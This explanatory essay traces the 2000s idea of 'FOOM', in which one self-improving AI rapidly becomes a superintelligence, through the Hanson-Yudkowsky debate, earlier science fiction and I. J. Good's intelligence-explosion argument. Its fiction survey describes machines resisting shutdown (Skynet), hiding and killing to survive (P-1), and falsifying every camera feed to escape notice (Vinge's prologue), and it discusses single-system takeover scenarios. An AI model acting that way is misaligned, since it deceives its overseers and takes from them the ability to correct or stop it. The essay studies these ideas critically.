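# Seed AI, recursive self-improvement and "FOOM" in AI risk writing of the 2000s

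## What the picture was and who drew it

In the late 1990s and the 2000s, a small circle of writers on artificial intelligence (AI) shared a forecast of how machines would overtake people. In it, one computer program reaches roughly human ability. It can then do its programmers' work, so it rewrites its own code. The new version is better at rewriting code, and does it again. Within days, or even hours, the program becomes a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. Their slang for this was "FOOM", apparently a sound effect.

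The clearest short statement came from a critic, the economist Robin Hanson, who in November 2008 summarized the argument of his fellow blogger, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, as he understood it. In this account, a machine can rewrite all of its source code, whereas people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. The smarter the machine gets, the faster it gets smarter, and a system with a higher growth rate eventually passes every slower one. So a single computer might go "in a few days" from less than human intelligence to the power to take over the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, print this summary beside Yudkowsky's reply. He did not dispute the few days, and he restated the argument as a claim about curves, in which a self-improving AI stays flat below a certain threshold and goes "FOOM" above it. A month later, in *Hard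 Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky called Hanson's version just one entry, "albeit a major one", in a longer list of possible courses, and declined to make numerical predictions about any of them.

In 2011 he described the setting with a phrase borrowed from someone else, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team of programmers adds some deep insight of its own to the published science, works in the basement for a while, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

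### From Good to the Singularity Institute

The idea was about forty years old by then. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", and in 1965 he named it the intelligence explosion. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces hints of the idea to lectures by John von Neumann in 1949 and a paper by Alan Turing in 1951. In 1970 Good proposed an association to study the matter, and he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

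Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, supplied the word "Singularity". By Yudkowsky's account, Vinge was trying to write a story about a man who raises his intelligence through a brain-computer link, and found that he could not imagine what came next. The editor John Campbell rejected the story: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* recounts that Vinge began speaking about the concept in the 1980s and wrote an article about it in 1993. The article predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years.

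Much of what followed happened by e-mail. The Extropians were enthusiasts for radical technology, and many later ideas about AI risk were first discussed on their mailing list, which began in 1991. Yudkowsky was a teenager when he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity", on 18 November 1996 according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. Two years later Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians list. Hanson's invitation list included Good and Yudkowsky, so the project linked nearly all the main figures ten years before the debate that made "FOOM" a catchword.

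Some of the Extropians wanted less talk and more action. Yudkowsky's *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) announced a mailing list for people who meant to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible". He hoped to attract Internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers. Another list, SL4, followed in February 2000. Its name is short for "Shock Level Four" and comes from Yudkowsky's idea that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many shock levels above what they already know. A long-time member writes in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the main subject there was AI of general, human-like ability, and whether it would be safe by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous.

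In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its official mission, which the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes from a tax form, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By MIRI's account, the founders wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky realised only between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such a machine with human values would be a problem. The forecast of a fast takeoff therefore served at first as a reason to hurry and only later as a reason for care, which makes it hard to explain as a product of fear alone.

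### The debate of 2008

Overcoming Bias was a group blog about errors of reasoning. It started in November 2006 and had a few dozen authors, but its *About* page credits most of the posts to Hanson and Yudkowsky. The two first argued there about the intelligence explosion in June 2008, and the main run of posts followed in November and December. They mostly took turns posting essays of a few pages, and continued the argument in the comments. In the book, the exchange fills 55 chapters, three of them by guests Carl Shulman and James Miller.

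In an article of the same year, Hanson expected the arrival of machine intelligence to cut the doubling time of the world economy from about fifteen years to somewhere between a week and a month. But he doubted that the jump would happen inside one project while the rest of the world stayed as it was.

Yudkowsky moved to a sister blog, Less Wrong, early in 2009, but he and Robin Hanson continued their argument. On 29 June 2011 they debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Audience members wrote down their positions beforehand and kept a second sheet for a vote at the end. In 2013 MIRI published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a book containing the blog posts, a transcript of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala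 and a technical report in which Yudkowsky restated his case more systematically.

In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2013), who read all 730 pages of the book, found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of it. More usefully, he remarked that Hanson extends past trends, while Yudkowsky reasons from mechanisms to an event that nobody has yet seen. Readers who trust only trends will therefore find little in the picture to persuade them, and those who accept reasoning from mechanisms have to check each mechanism.

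### The terms

The vocabulary has caused confusion from early on. Yudkowsky opened the 2011 debate by explaining that "singularity" had changed meaning since the founders put it in the institute's name, and that with foresight they would have called it the "Good Institute". In Vinge's sense, the Singularity is the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which older models of the future stop working. It need not involve a computer program, since people with improved brains would count. Good's intelligence explosion is the runaway improvement that follows once machines can design better machines than people can.

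In recursive self-improvement, the mechanism behind the runaway, a system improves the abilities it uses to improve itself, so each gain helps produce the next. How far this goes depends on the returns on reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement the system gets from using its current ability to improve itself. A seed AI is a program built to do this. It starts below or near human level and can understand and rewrite its own code and design. LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits the term to Yudkowsky.

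"Takeoff" refers to the passage from roughly human level to superintelligence. The glossary of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defines a hard takeoff as one that happens "over the course of days or hours". Häggström, summarising the scenario twelve years later, allowed weeks, and the term now usually covers anything from hours to weeks. A soft takeoff takes years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later divided the range differently. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading notes on his book, says his slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one as little as minutes.

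FOOM is narrower than any of these, because it means a hard takeoff by one self-improving system. The claim that the explosion happens inside one project or system, rather than across the whole economy, is called locality. Thinking fast is of limited use to a program that must wait for people to build things. Yudkowsky's answer was rapid infrastructure, technology that would let a fast mind act fast in the physical world. He mainly had in mind molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects molecule by molecule.

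Cunningham (2026) compared definitions from Good onwards in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* and found that most terms in this field never spread beyond the publication that coined them. "Intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement" are among the few that did, but the meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has changed. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic used it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Clark also described a more "prosaic" version, in which AI produces a compounding speed-up in the laboratories' own work. Neither usage specifies a single program or a timescale of days, so evidence for recursive self-improvement in the current sense is not necessarily evidence for FOOM.

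### The parts of the picture

People have accepted some parts of the forecast and rejected others ever since it appeared, so it helps to consider its claims separately. Hanson accepted that progress would accelerate but rejected the claim that it would be concentrated in one place. One commenter under *Hard Takeoff* thought that computers might surpass people in every respect without ever being able to redesign themselves. Another argued that even rapid self-improvement might come after years or decades of notice, if it cannot begin until an AI is able to rewrite an AI textbook.

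| Part | The claim | What happens if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Near human level there is a point where an AI becomes able to improve its own design, and progress changes sharply there. | Machines take over research piece by piece, with no special moment. |
| Self-redesign loop | The program improves the abilities that it uses to improve itself. | Machines may still become very able, at a pace that human researchers set. |
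| Accelerating growth | Each gain makes the next one bigger or quicker. | The loop starts and then runs down. |
| Time scale | The whole climb takes hours or days. | The takeoff is soft, over years or decades. |
| Little warning | Outsiders notice too little, too late. | Rivals and governments can prepare, even for a fast climb. |
| Single winner | One system ends up ahead of everybody else. | Many systems, firms and countries rise together. |

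The parts support one another to some extent. If the climb takes only a few hours, rivals have no time to copy anything, which makes a single winner more likely. But the full picture requires all six parts, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. Someone who finds the loop convincing but doubts the time scale has reason to doubt the whole forecast at least as much.

### Where an idea comes from and what justifies it

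Several of these parts are familiar from films. In an awakening plot, a machine or network suddenly becomes a mind and quickly passes out of human control. Debating Yudkowsky at Jane Street, Hanson said the basement project reminded him of the James Bond villain with an island full of inventions and minions in jumpsuits, or of Captain Nemo, who developed a whole submarine technology with a handful of companions. He called this "wonderful fiction", but said that in the real world small isolated groups do not out-invent everybody else. Yudkowsky knew that stories can influence forecasts, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* he discussed Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* and noted a trade-off between drama and realism in depictions of the future. Fiction writers like sudden events and a single antagonist because they make good plots, whether or not they are likely, so a forecast that shares these features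 deserves a closer look.

For each part, that means asking whether it appeared in fiction before anyone offered it as a forecast, whether the person who offered it knew that fiction, and whether it has premises that would support it even if nobody had written the story. Publication dates and an author's reading can show where a belief came from, but whether it is justified depends on the premises.

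Computer worms show why the two need separate treatment. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine across a network, and Muehlhauser credits the concept to a novel, John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). Suppose an engineer read the novel in 1976 and began to warn people about worms. The warning would have come from science fiction, but it would have been correct. Networked computers accept data and programs from one another, a program can copy itself, and defences have flaws. All of this was true regardless of the novel, and real worms did spread. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of its source the genetic fallacy. But if we learned that the engineer's only reason for the warning was that the novel made worms vivid, we would know that nobody had yet given a reason to believe it, and the claim would be an open question again.

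People also look for arguments to support what they already think, so a published argument may not be where the belief came from. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky argued that if computer speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, it will double after ever shorter intervals once computers do the research themselves, until the intervals shrink to nothing. By 2008, as Häggström points out, Yudkowsky had distanced himself from this argument and expected better software to matter more than faster hardware, but his conclusion had not changed. This doesn't discredit the conclusion, since mathematicians often replace bad proofs of true theorems. But the belief may have had some other support from the start, which we can't identify from the later, better argument.

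## Machines that wake up in fiction, 1932 to 1992

Science-fiction writers wrote about machines with minds of their own for decades before Good described an explosion in 1959. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *AI* entry calls one version of the plot the "waking up" trope. It says early writers tended to assume that intelligence would follow naturally once engineers had built a suitable robot or computer, while later writers had it emerge unplanned when a data-handling system became complex enough. Neither version requires the machine to improve itself, the step on which the forecast of FOOM depends.

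### Waking up by sheer size

Fredric Brown's *Answer* (1954) is less than a page long. Dwar Ev solders the last connection and throws a switch that joins the computers of 96 billion planets into one "supercalculator". Dwar Reyn, who is leading the ceremony, asks it whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses it shut. Trillions of people are watching, but they have no warning because the whole change happens between the throw of the switch and the first answer.

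In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", the world's telephone network becomes so interconnected that it comes alive. It causes chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems, and the journalist John Markoff, quoted in History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"*, compares its behaviour to a newborn baby's. By that comparison, the network does damage without meaning any harm, so it isn't an enemy in the way that Brown's machine is. The story's date is uncertain. History of Information gives 1961, while the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives January 1965 in one entry and January 1964 in another, *Computers*.

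In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the authorities on the Moon own a computer that is busy less than one per cent of the time, so they keep attaching more hardware to it. The narrator puts the human brain at about ten billion neurons. By its third year the computer, Mike, has more than one and a half times that number of "neuristors", the electronic equivalent. The next paragraph begins, "And woke up." Heinlein doesn't explain why having more parts than a brain should produce a mind.

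Reactor's *A self-aware computer and a revolution on the moon* (2010) describes Mike after his awakening as "slowly becoming a person". Only an inner circle of rebels knows that he is sentient, according to LibraryCat's description of the novel, and he joins their revolt against Earth for reasons of his own. In *Computers in Fiction* (2000), the literary scholar H. Bruce Franklin calls Mike's role perhaps the most sympathetic of any fictional computer's in those years. In fiction, then, a sudden awakening need not lead to an intelligence explosion or to a war between machines and people.

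In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), an American defence computer rapidly becomes self-aware and feels closer to its Soviet counterpart than to human beings. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, one of the two machines improves itself enough to take control of the planet. HAL, the spaceship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), already has a mind when he first appears. Franklin attributes HAL's breakdown to a conflict between his logical nature and a lie in his programming.

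The best-known awakening is Skynet's, the military network in the *Terminator* films. In the first film (1984) Reese, a soldier from the future, explains that people had trusted the defence computers to run everything. In the text of his speech reprinted by the study guide Shmoop, the network then "got smart", saw all people as a threat and "decided our fate in a microsecond". *Terminator 2* (1991) gives the date as 29 August 1997 and the death toll as three billion. It also changes the motive somewhat, since Skynet attacks unprovoked in Reese's version but is provoked in the sequel. According to an essay on the website of the arts organisation Rhizome, its creators tried to destroy it once it became self-aware, and it fought back.

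*Terminator 2* also has a line about Skynet learning at a "geometric" rate. A quantity grows geometrically if every step multiplies it by the same factor. Such growth can be very fast, but its doubling time stays the same, whereas in the FOOM picture each gain is supposed to make the next one bigger or quicker. Learning also differs from redesign, since a program can learn a great deal without changing how it learns.

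The loop in the *Terminator* films comes from time travel. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Terminator 2*, technology sent back from the future leads to the creation of the technology that caused the trouble. Skynet comes from a relic of its own future rather than from research on itself.

### Machines that improve themselves

*The Last Evolution* (1932), the oldest of these stories, is about machines that build better machines. Its author, John Campbell, later became an editor and rejected Vinge's story about a man with raised intelligence. *The Last Evolution* is set in 2538, when machines have already been thinking for themselves for decades, so it has no awakening. Invaders from another star arrive with a ray that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed. The machines destroy the first hundred ships, but nearly ten thousand more are a few days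 away.

Almost all the machines then work together on a new brain that contains everything they and their makers have ever learned. They finish it in a day and call it F-1. F-1 wrecks its own generators building F-2, which runs on a far stronger source of energy. F-2 decides that F-1 isn't worth repairing, since "my type is better". The invaders' main fleet kills everyone on Earth except two scientists, whom F-2 shields. F-2 then builds a power plant nearly five hundred feet high and uses it to make a mind of pure force. The new mind calls F-2 inefficient and tries to kill it, so F-2 destroys the mind and makes another. This second mind doubles in size while the others look on, and sends the invaders home without killing any of them. All of this takes a few days.

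Campbell also supplies an argument through Roal, one of the two scientists, who remarks that man cannot change himself in less than thousands of years, while the machines have already changed themselves since the first attack. Hanson listed much the same contrast among Yudkowsky's premises 76 years later. In other respects the story is very different from FOOM. Its many machines are loyal to people, except for the one that turns on F-2. The machines do the engineering, but the scientists watch every step and contribute the leaps of imagination. Roal's musings about the hydrogen atom lead F-1 to the new source of energy, and F-2 tells the two men that it is going to build "that which you hinted".

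In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student writes a program that breaks into computers and leaves a copy of itself on each one, with everything it has learned, including which attacks failed. It takes over 114 systems on its first day, according to Kirkus Reviews (1977), and survives its creator's attempts to get rid of it. Three years later it contacts him. By then it is self-aware and controls almost every computer in the United States. P-1 explains that its instructions to find more resources and avoid detection worked rather like hunger and fear, and that these, with enough storage, made it a mind.

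Much of this is growth in size, but the growth reinforces itself, because every captured computer helps to capture others and every failure improves the next attempt. *AI Risk & Opportunity* also credits P-1 with new insights into how to improve its own intelligence. P-1 wants better hardware too, but has to pay its creator to develop a new kind of memory large enough to hold the whole program. Ryan's story therefore has a self-improvement loop, but parts of it run only as fast as a small engineering company can work. P-1 is dangerous but not an enemy of mankind. It arranges the death of an investigator it considers a threat, yet the Kirkus reviewer found its character "outrageously fetching".

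Greg Bear expanded his story "Blood Music" (1983) into a novel in 1985. In the novel, as Franklin describes it, biochips meant for medicine accidentally turn DNA molecules into living computers, which transform the human species. In a talk on the Singularity, Vinge (2005) chose the original story as his one example of a hard takeoff, which he defined as a transition that might take less than 100 hours and has no "obvious precursors". The intelligence in "Blood Music" is spread over many cells, so it is hard to call it a single machine, and the only thing it visibly redesigns is people.

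The prologue of Vinge's own novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) comes closest to FOOM. A group of human programmers finds an archive lost for five billion years and follows its "recipes" to build a local network that is faster than anything at home. For six months or a year they notice hardly anything wrong. By then the network contains a mind that falsifies every camera feed and every message from home. It is "barely three days old" when two stray programs that began as copies of two members of the group discuss what to do about it. Some days later it changes more in ten seconds than a human civilisation does in ten thousand years.

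In Vinge's account, each hour near the end is longer for the new mind than all the time before, and soon afterwards each second is as long as all the time before. If an hour contains as much thought as everything before it, the total doubles within that hour. If a single second can later do the same, the doubling time has shrunk from an hour to a second. This growth is steeper than Skynet's and resembles the growth in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, where computer speed doubles at ever shorter intervals.

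But the new mind has lived before. Somebody or something destroyed it, and the archive preserved most of the instructions for rebuilding it. The mind searches the archive for any missing pieces. Even if the prologue were fact, it would show only that a superintelligence can be restored quickly from a stored design, which is easier than working out the design. The archive also contains a rival made to destroy the mind, and Vinge's working notes make clear that the rival escapes. Some of the humans suspect the truth and spend days loading their children, in cold sleep, onto a ship that gets away.

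### The works side by side

| Work | What sets it off | Does the machine redesign itself? | How long it takes | One machine? | Is anyone warned? | Hostile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, "The Last Evolution" (1932) | An alien attack | Yes, over several generations, with human ideas | A few days | No, many | Yes, scientists watch throughout | No, apart from one failed design |
| Brown, "Answer" (1954) | A switch that links all computers | No | An instant | Yes | No | Yes |
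| Clarke, "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1960s) | The growth of the telephone network | No | Sudden | Yes | No | Harmful, but like a baby |
| Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | Hardware that people keep adding | No | Wakes at once after years of additions, then matures slowly | Yes | Only a few friends know | No, he helps the rebels |
| Ryan, *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | A student's program that spreads itself | Yes, partly through people it pays | About three years | Yes, spread over many computers | No, it hides | When threatened |
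| Bear, "Blood Music" (1983) | An accident with biochips | It remakes human bodies | Days | No, a multitude of cells | No | It acts like a plague |
| *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991) | Control of all defence systems | No, it learns | A microsecond to decide on war | Yes | Only by time travellers | Yes |
| Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep*, prologue (1992) | Recipes from an ancient archive | Yes, from an old design | Months unnoticed, then days, then seconds | Yes, with a hidden rival | Some suspect, and a few escape | Yes |

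Six of the eight works in the table have a single machine, and only in Campbell's do people follow events openly from start to finish. This matches what a reader who knows mainly the later works might expect of most awakening plots, which is one machine and no warning. Such a reader might also expect a sudden threshold, and might think that repeated self-redesign is rare and found chiefly in P-1 and Vinge.

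In Brown, Clarke, Heinlein and the *Terminator* films, the machines have a clear moment of awakening, when they gain awareness or simply power. In the FOOM picture, by contrast, the critical point comes when a program becomes able to improve its own design, which might happen without the program being aware of anything. Vinge makes a similar distinction, remarking in his prologue that "self-awareness is much over-rated" and that most automation works better without it.

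Self-redesign is less common than the other features, occurring in three of the eight works, or four of nine if *Colossus* counts. But Campbell used it in 1932, long before Ryan or Vinge, and made it the centre of his plot. His story has almost nothing else in common with the later ones, so for a long time some stories had machines that improve themselves in full view of their human friends, and others had machines that wake up suddenly and take over. Of the eight, only Vinge's prologue combines all the features, and by 1992 Vinge had been talking about the Singularity for years as something that might really happen.

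These counts don't measure how common anything is in science fiction as a whole, because the eight works were chosen for being famous or for being cited by people who write about AI risk. Such people naturally notice stories that resemble their own forecast. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists plenty of others that would change the figures. In the series that Campbell began with "The Machine" (1935), a kindly machine intelligence leaves mankind so that people won't stagnate by depending on it. Isaac Asimov consistently favoured the idea of a society run by machines. In Algis Budrys's *Michaelmas* (1976), a program for making free telephone calls gradually comes to oversee the world's network.

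The writers also did not work independently. In Murray Leinster's comic story "A Logic Named Joe", published in 1946, the narrator assures readers, in a passage that Franklin quotes, that Joe isn't like the "ambitious robots you read about" that decide to wipe out the human race. The hostile machine was already familiar enough to joke about. Eight stories that draw on a common source are much weaker evidence than eight invented separately would be.

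### Why writers like a sudden event and a single machine

Brown's plot also circulates as a joke. Programmers feed a computer the sum of human knowledge and ask it whether there is a god, and it answers, "There is now." Atari Archives' *The computer in science fiction* points out that this takes four sentences as a joke, two hours as a film and a whole book as a novel. The plot works at any length because it involves a single machine and a single moment. If a thousand companies each automated a little more of their work every year for thirty years, the result for mankind might be much the same, but there would be no single machine to question and no single moment for the answer.

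A single machine can be a character, with a voice and intentions, and the heroes can try to switch it off. In "Answer", Dwar Ev's leap for the switch is the only human resistance, and readers understand it at once. The *Terminator* films need a particular day and a particular invention because a time traveler could not prevent a general trend. Authorities with proper warning might turn the machine off at the start, so Heinlein and Ryan both rely on a secret shared by the machine and a few sympathetic characters.

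Speed lets a story keep the same few characters from beginning to end. Vinge's notes show him adjusting the pace. In one, he writes that the current version of the prologue "changes the timing", because the refugee ship now leaves when the new mind is born. In others, he checks how many months have passed or questions a gap of three seconds. In the printed text the escape becomes a race, and the new mind gets into the fleeing warship's computers with milliseconds to spare. Nothing about superintelligence required the birth and the escape to coincide, but the chapter is much better because they do.

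Vinge wrote in his 2005 talk that a hard takeoff offers "lots of fun stories", though few that anyone would want to be part of. He suggested stories about an innocent experiment that goes wrong, a possibly accidental marketing triumph, and the climax of a military arms race.

Rapid self-improvement is hard to turn into a story, however, as Yudkowsky pointed out while still a teenager. In a 1998 mailing-list message, *Singularity*, he argued that slow improvement of human brains is "great for stories" because it leaves years in which things can happen to people. An AI that improves itself directly is so hard to write about that the author needs some device to hold it back, and he gave Vinge's novel as an example. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Vinge, Vernor*, the novel's galaxy is divided into zones, and minds beyond the human level can exist only in the outer ones,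 so the human characters have somewhere to survive. Yudkowsky nevertheless expected the real Singularity to come from AI.

The eight works fit his remark fairly well. Those with the fastest machines mostly keep the explosion away from the main action. Brown puts it in the last few lines, Vinge in the prologue, and the first *Terminator* film in the characters' past or future, depending on who is speaking. Heinlein and Ryan, who wanted a machine that people could talk to for a whole novel, let theirs develop over years. Campbell did try to follow the improvement from stage to stage. When F-1 builds its successor, he says the new design has a stronger source of energy and a memory without limit. But he doesn't explain how any of it works, and instead describes whirling tentacles, white-hot metal and blue lightning.

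He could hardly have done otherwise, since nobody can explain how an invention works if they can't make it. This may be why self-redesign is the rarest of the main ingredients. The encyclopedia notes that relatively few science-fiction novels explain in any theoretical detail how an AI comes to exist, and a writer can wake a machine with a switch or a lightning bolt in one sentence. Convenience for the writer is therefore a good explanation of the single machine and the sudden awakening, but not of the self-redesign loop.

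## I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

In Campbell's 1932 story, a scientist remarks that machines can change themselves far faster than people can. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, made an argument out of a similar thought. He set out the idea of an intelligence explosion three times between 1959 and 1965. Most people know only the last version, and usually only part of one paragraph.

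### Three versions

The first comes from an IBM research report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). The perceptron was an early neural network, a machine that learns by adjusting the connections between simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. Good wrote that a machine that is "good enough" can start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. He predicted that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he wrote, would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

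Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good described how engineers might build a machine capable of designing a better one. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but that the human form took only a million of those years. He concluded that most of the work lies in the early stages, and that the main problem is perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, even though a lizard can't play draughts. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People would train the machine much as they train children, by demonstration, reward and correction, and later by talking to it. Then they would "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

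At this stage, he wrote, there would be "an explosive development in science". In a note he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had moved before. Medicine, for example, would advance by "giant strides every month", and the machines might push human scientists into the background. He guessed, "for what it is worth", that this would happen in 1978. In this version science explodes, and the definition of "explosive" is fairly modest. If machines made medicine advance ten times as fast as any science ever had, that would presumably qualify, even if each new machine took years to build.

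The best-known version of Good's argument grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good then turned to a theory of how the brain works, because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

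Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design even better machines. This would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human minds far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

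Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody built it in 1978 or by 2000. These missed predictions suggest that he underestimated how hard the engineering was, but they don't directly count against his inference, which concerns what happens once the machine exists.

### Von Neumann, Turing and Minsky

The mathematician John von Neumann thought before Good did that machine-building might have a threshold. Muehlhauser quotes two statements by von Neumann, who had noticed a conflict between two obvious facts. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines can only produce things simpler than themselves. Yet living things reproduce, and simple organisms have evolved into far more complicated ones.

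In lectures in 1948 and 1949, von Neumann suggested that automata below a critical size can make only simpler automata, but that above it the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". By "explosive" he meant that complexity keeps growing from one automaton to the next, however long that takes. He guessed that the critical number of elementary parts was in the millions, and admitted he had no proper definition of complication. He thought living things were too poorly understood to settle the question, so he argued from artificial automata that can reproduce themselves and are described completely on paper.

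In 1951 Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control, for which he referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. His reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Those are reasons to expect machines to learn a great deal, but they don't require any machine to design another. According to the filmmaker Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Turing and Good had talked about intelligent machines during the war, so it is not surprising that both later expected machines to overtake people.

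The AI researcher Marvin Minsky gave the most specific account of the threshold in September 1966, a year after Good's paper, in a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. He wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. The programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, which is roughly the software equivalent of von Neumann's lower case. Once programs had "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", Minsky wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". A program might meet his two conditions while being worse than people at most other things, whereas Good's 1965 machine has to be better than everyone at every intellectual activity.

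### The inference, step by step

Good needed more steps than he wrote down. In full, the inference of 1965 goes roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
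5. The same is true of each machine that follows.
6. So machine intelligence goes on rising until it is far beyond ours.

Good stated the first three steps and the last. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the other two 45 years later, in *The Singularity* (2010). He pointed out that a machine better than people at designing machines can design a new machine more intelligent than the best one people can design. If people designed the first machine, the new machine is more intelligent than the one that designed it.

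Steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault because they follow from the definition. Oddly, though, a machine that far surpasses everybody at everything is already a superintelligence, so people have already fallen behind when the explosion starts. FOOM is about the rise from human level to superintelligence, and Good's 1965 argument starts after that rise.

Good made a separate argument, based on cost, about the step from human-level machines to ultraintelligent ones. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". In a passage that Barrat reprints, Good called this an example of how highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary abilities at all, they could build an ultraintelligent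 one for twice the money. The baby Newton of 1962 is much the same idea. If Good was right about the cost, human engineers could get from human level to superintelligence with a bigger budget, and no machine would have to improve itself.

Step 4 is weaker than it looks. Good compared the machine with "any man however clever", meaning one person at a time. But thousands of people would have contributed to the first ultraintelligent machine over decades, most of them without knowing it, by inventing the components, the programming methods and the mathematics. The machine might design better than any one of them and still be unable to improve on their combined work. Step 5 therefore requires a machine that surpasses a whole research community, or enough copies of the machine to form a community of their own.

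Good's definition guarantees that the machine can design machines, but a real machine might be brilliant at law and medicine and too poor at engineering to start an intelligence explosion. It might also be a superb engineer and poor at everything else. Chalmers showed that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It needs one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still. Improving that ability must also improve others that people care about, such as doing science or waging war. Chalmers regarded the extent to which abilities improve together as an open question, and he thought the link more plausible for science than for happiness.

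### The premise about proportion

Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements might keep getting smaller, and Chalmers made this problem central to his analysis. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His three premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each assumes that no war, deliberate ban or similar obstacle stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems.

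Good's reasoning supports the third premise of Chalmers's argument. Chalmers's version of that reasoning starts from a machine only slightly more intelligent than the best human minds, so it covers the progress from there to the machine Good defined, which far surpasses any human. This version depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

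Some arithmetic shows why the thesis matters. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent after 49 generations. In an example that Chalmers gave, the gains instead shrink from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it could, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

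Chalmers considered diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious obstacle of their type. He replied that gains of 10 per cent would, if anything, probably lead to breakthroughs and so to larger gains in the next generation. He argued that relatively small differences in design ability have large effects even among people, since Turing designed a computer while an average person designs nothing important. He added that even if returns do diminish, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion.

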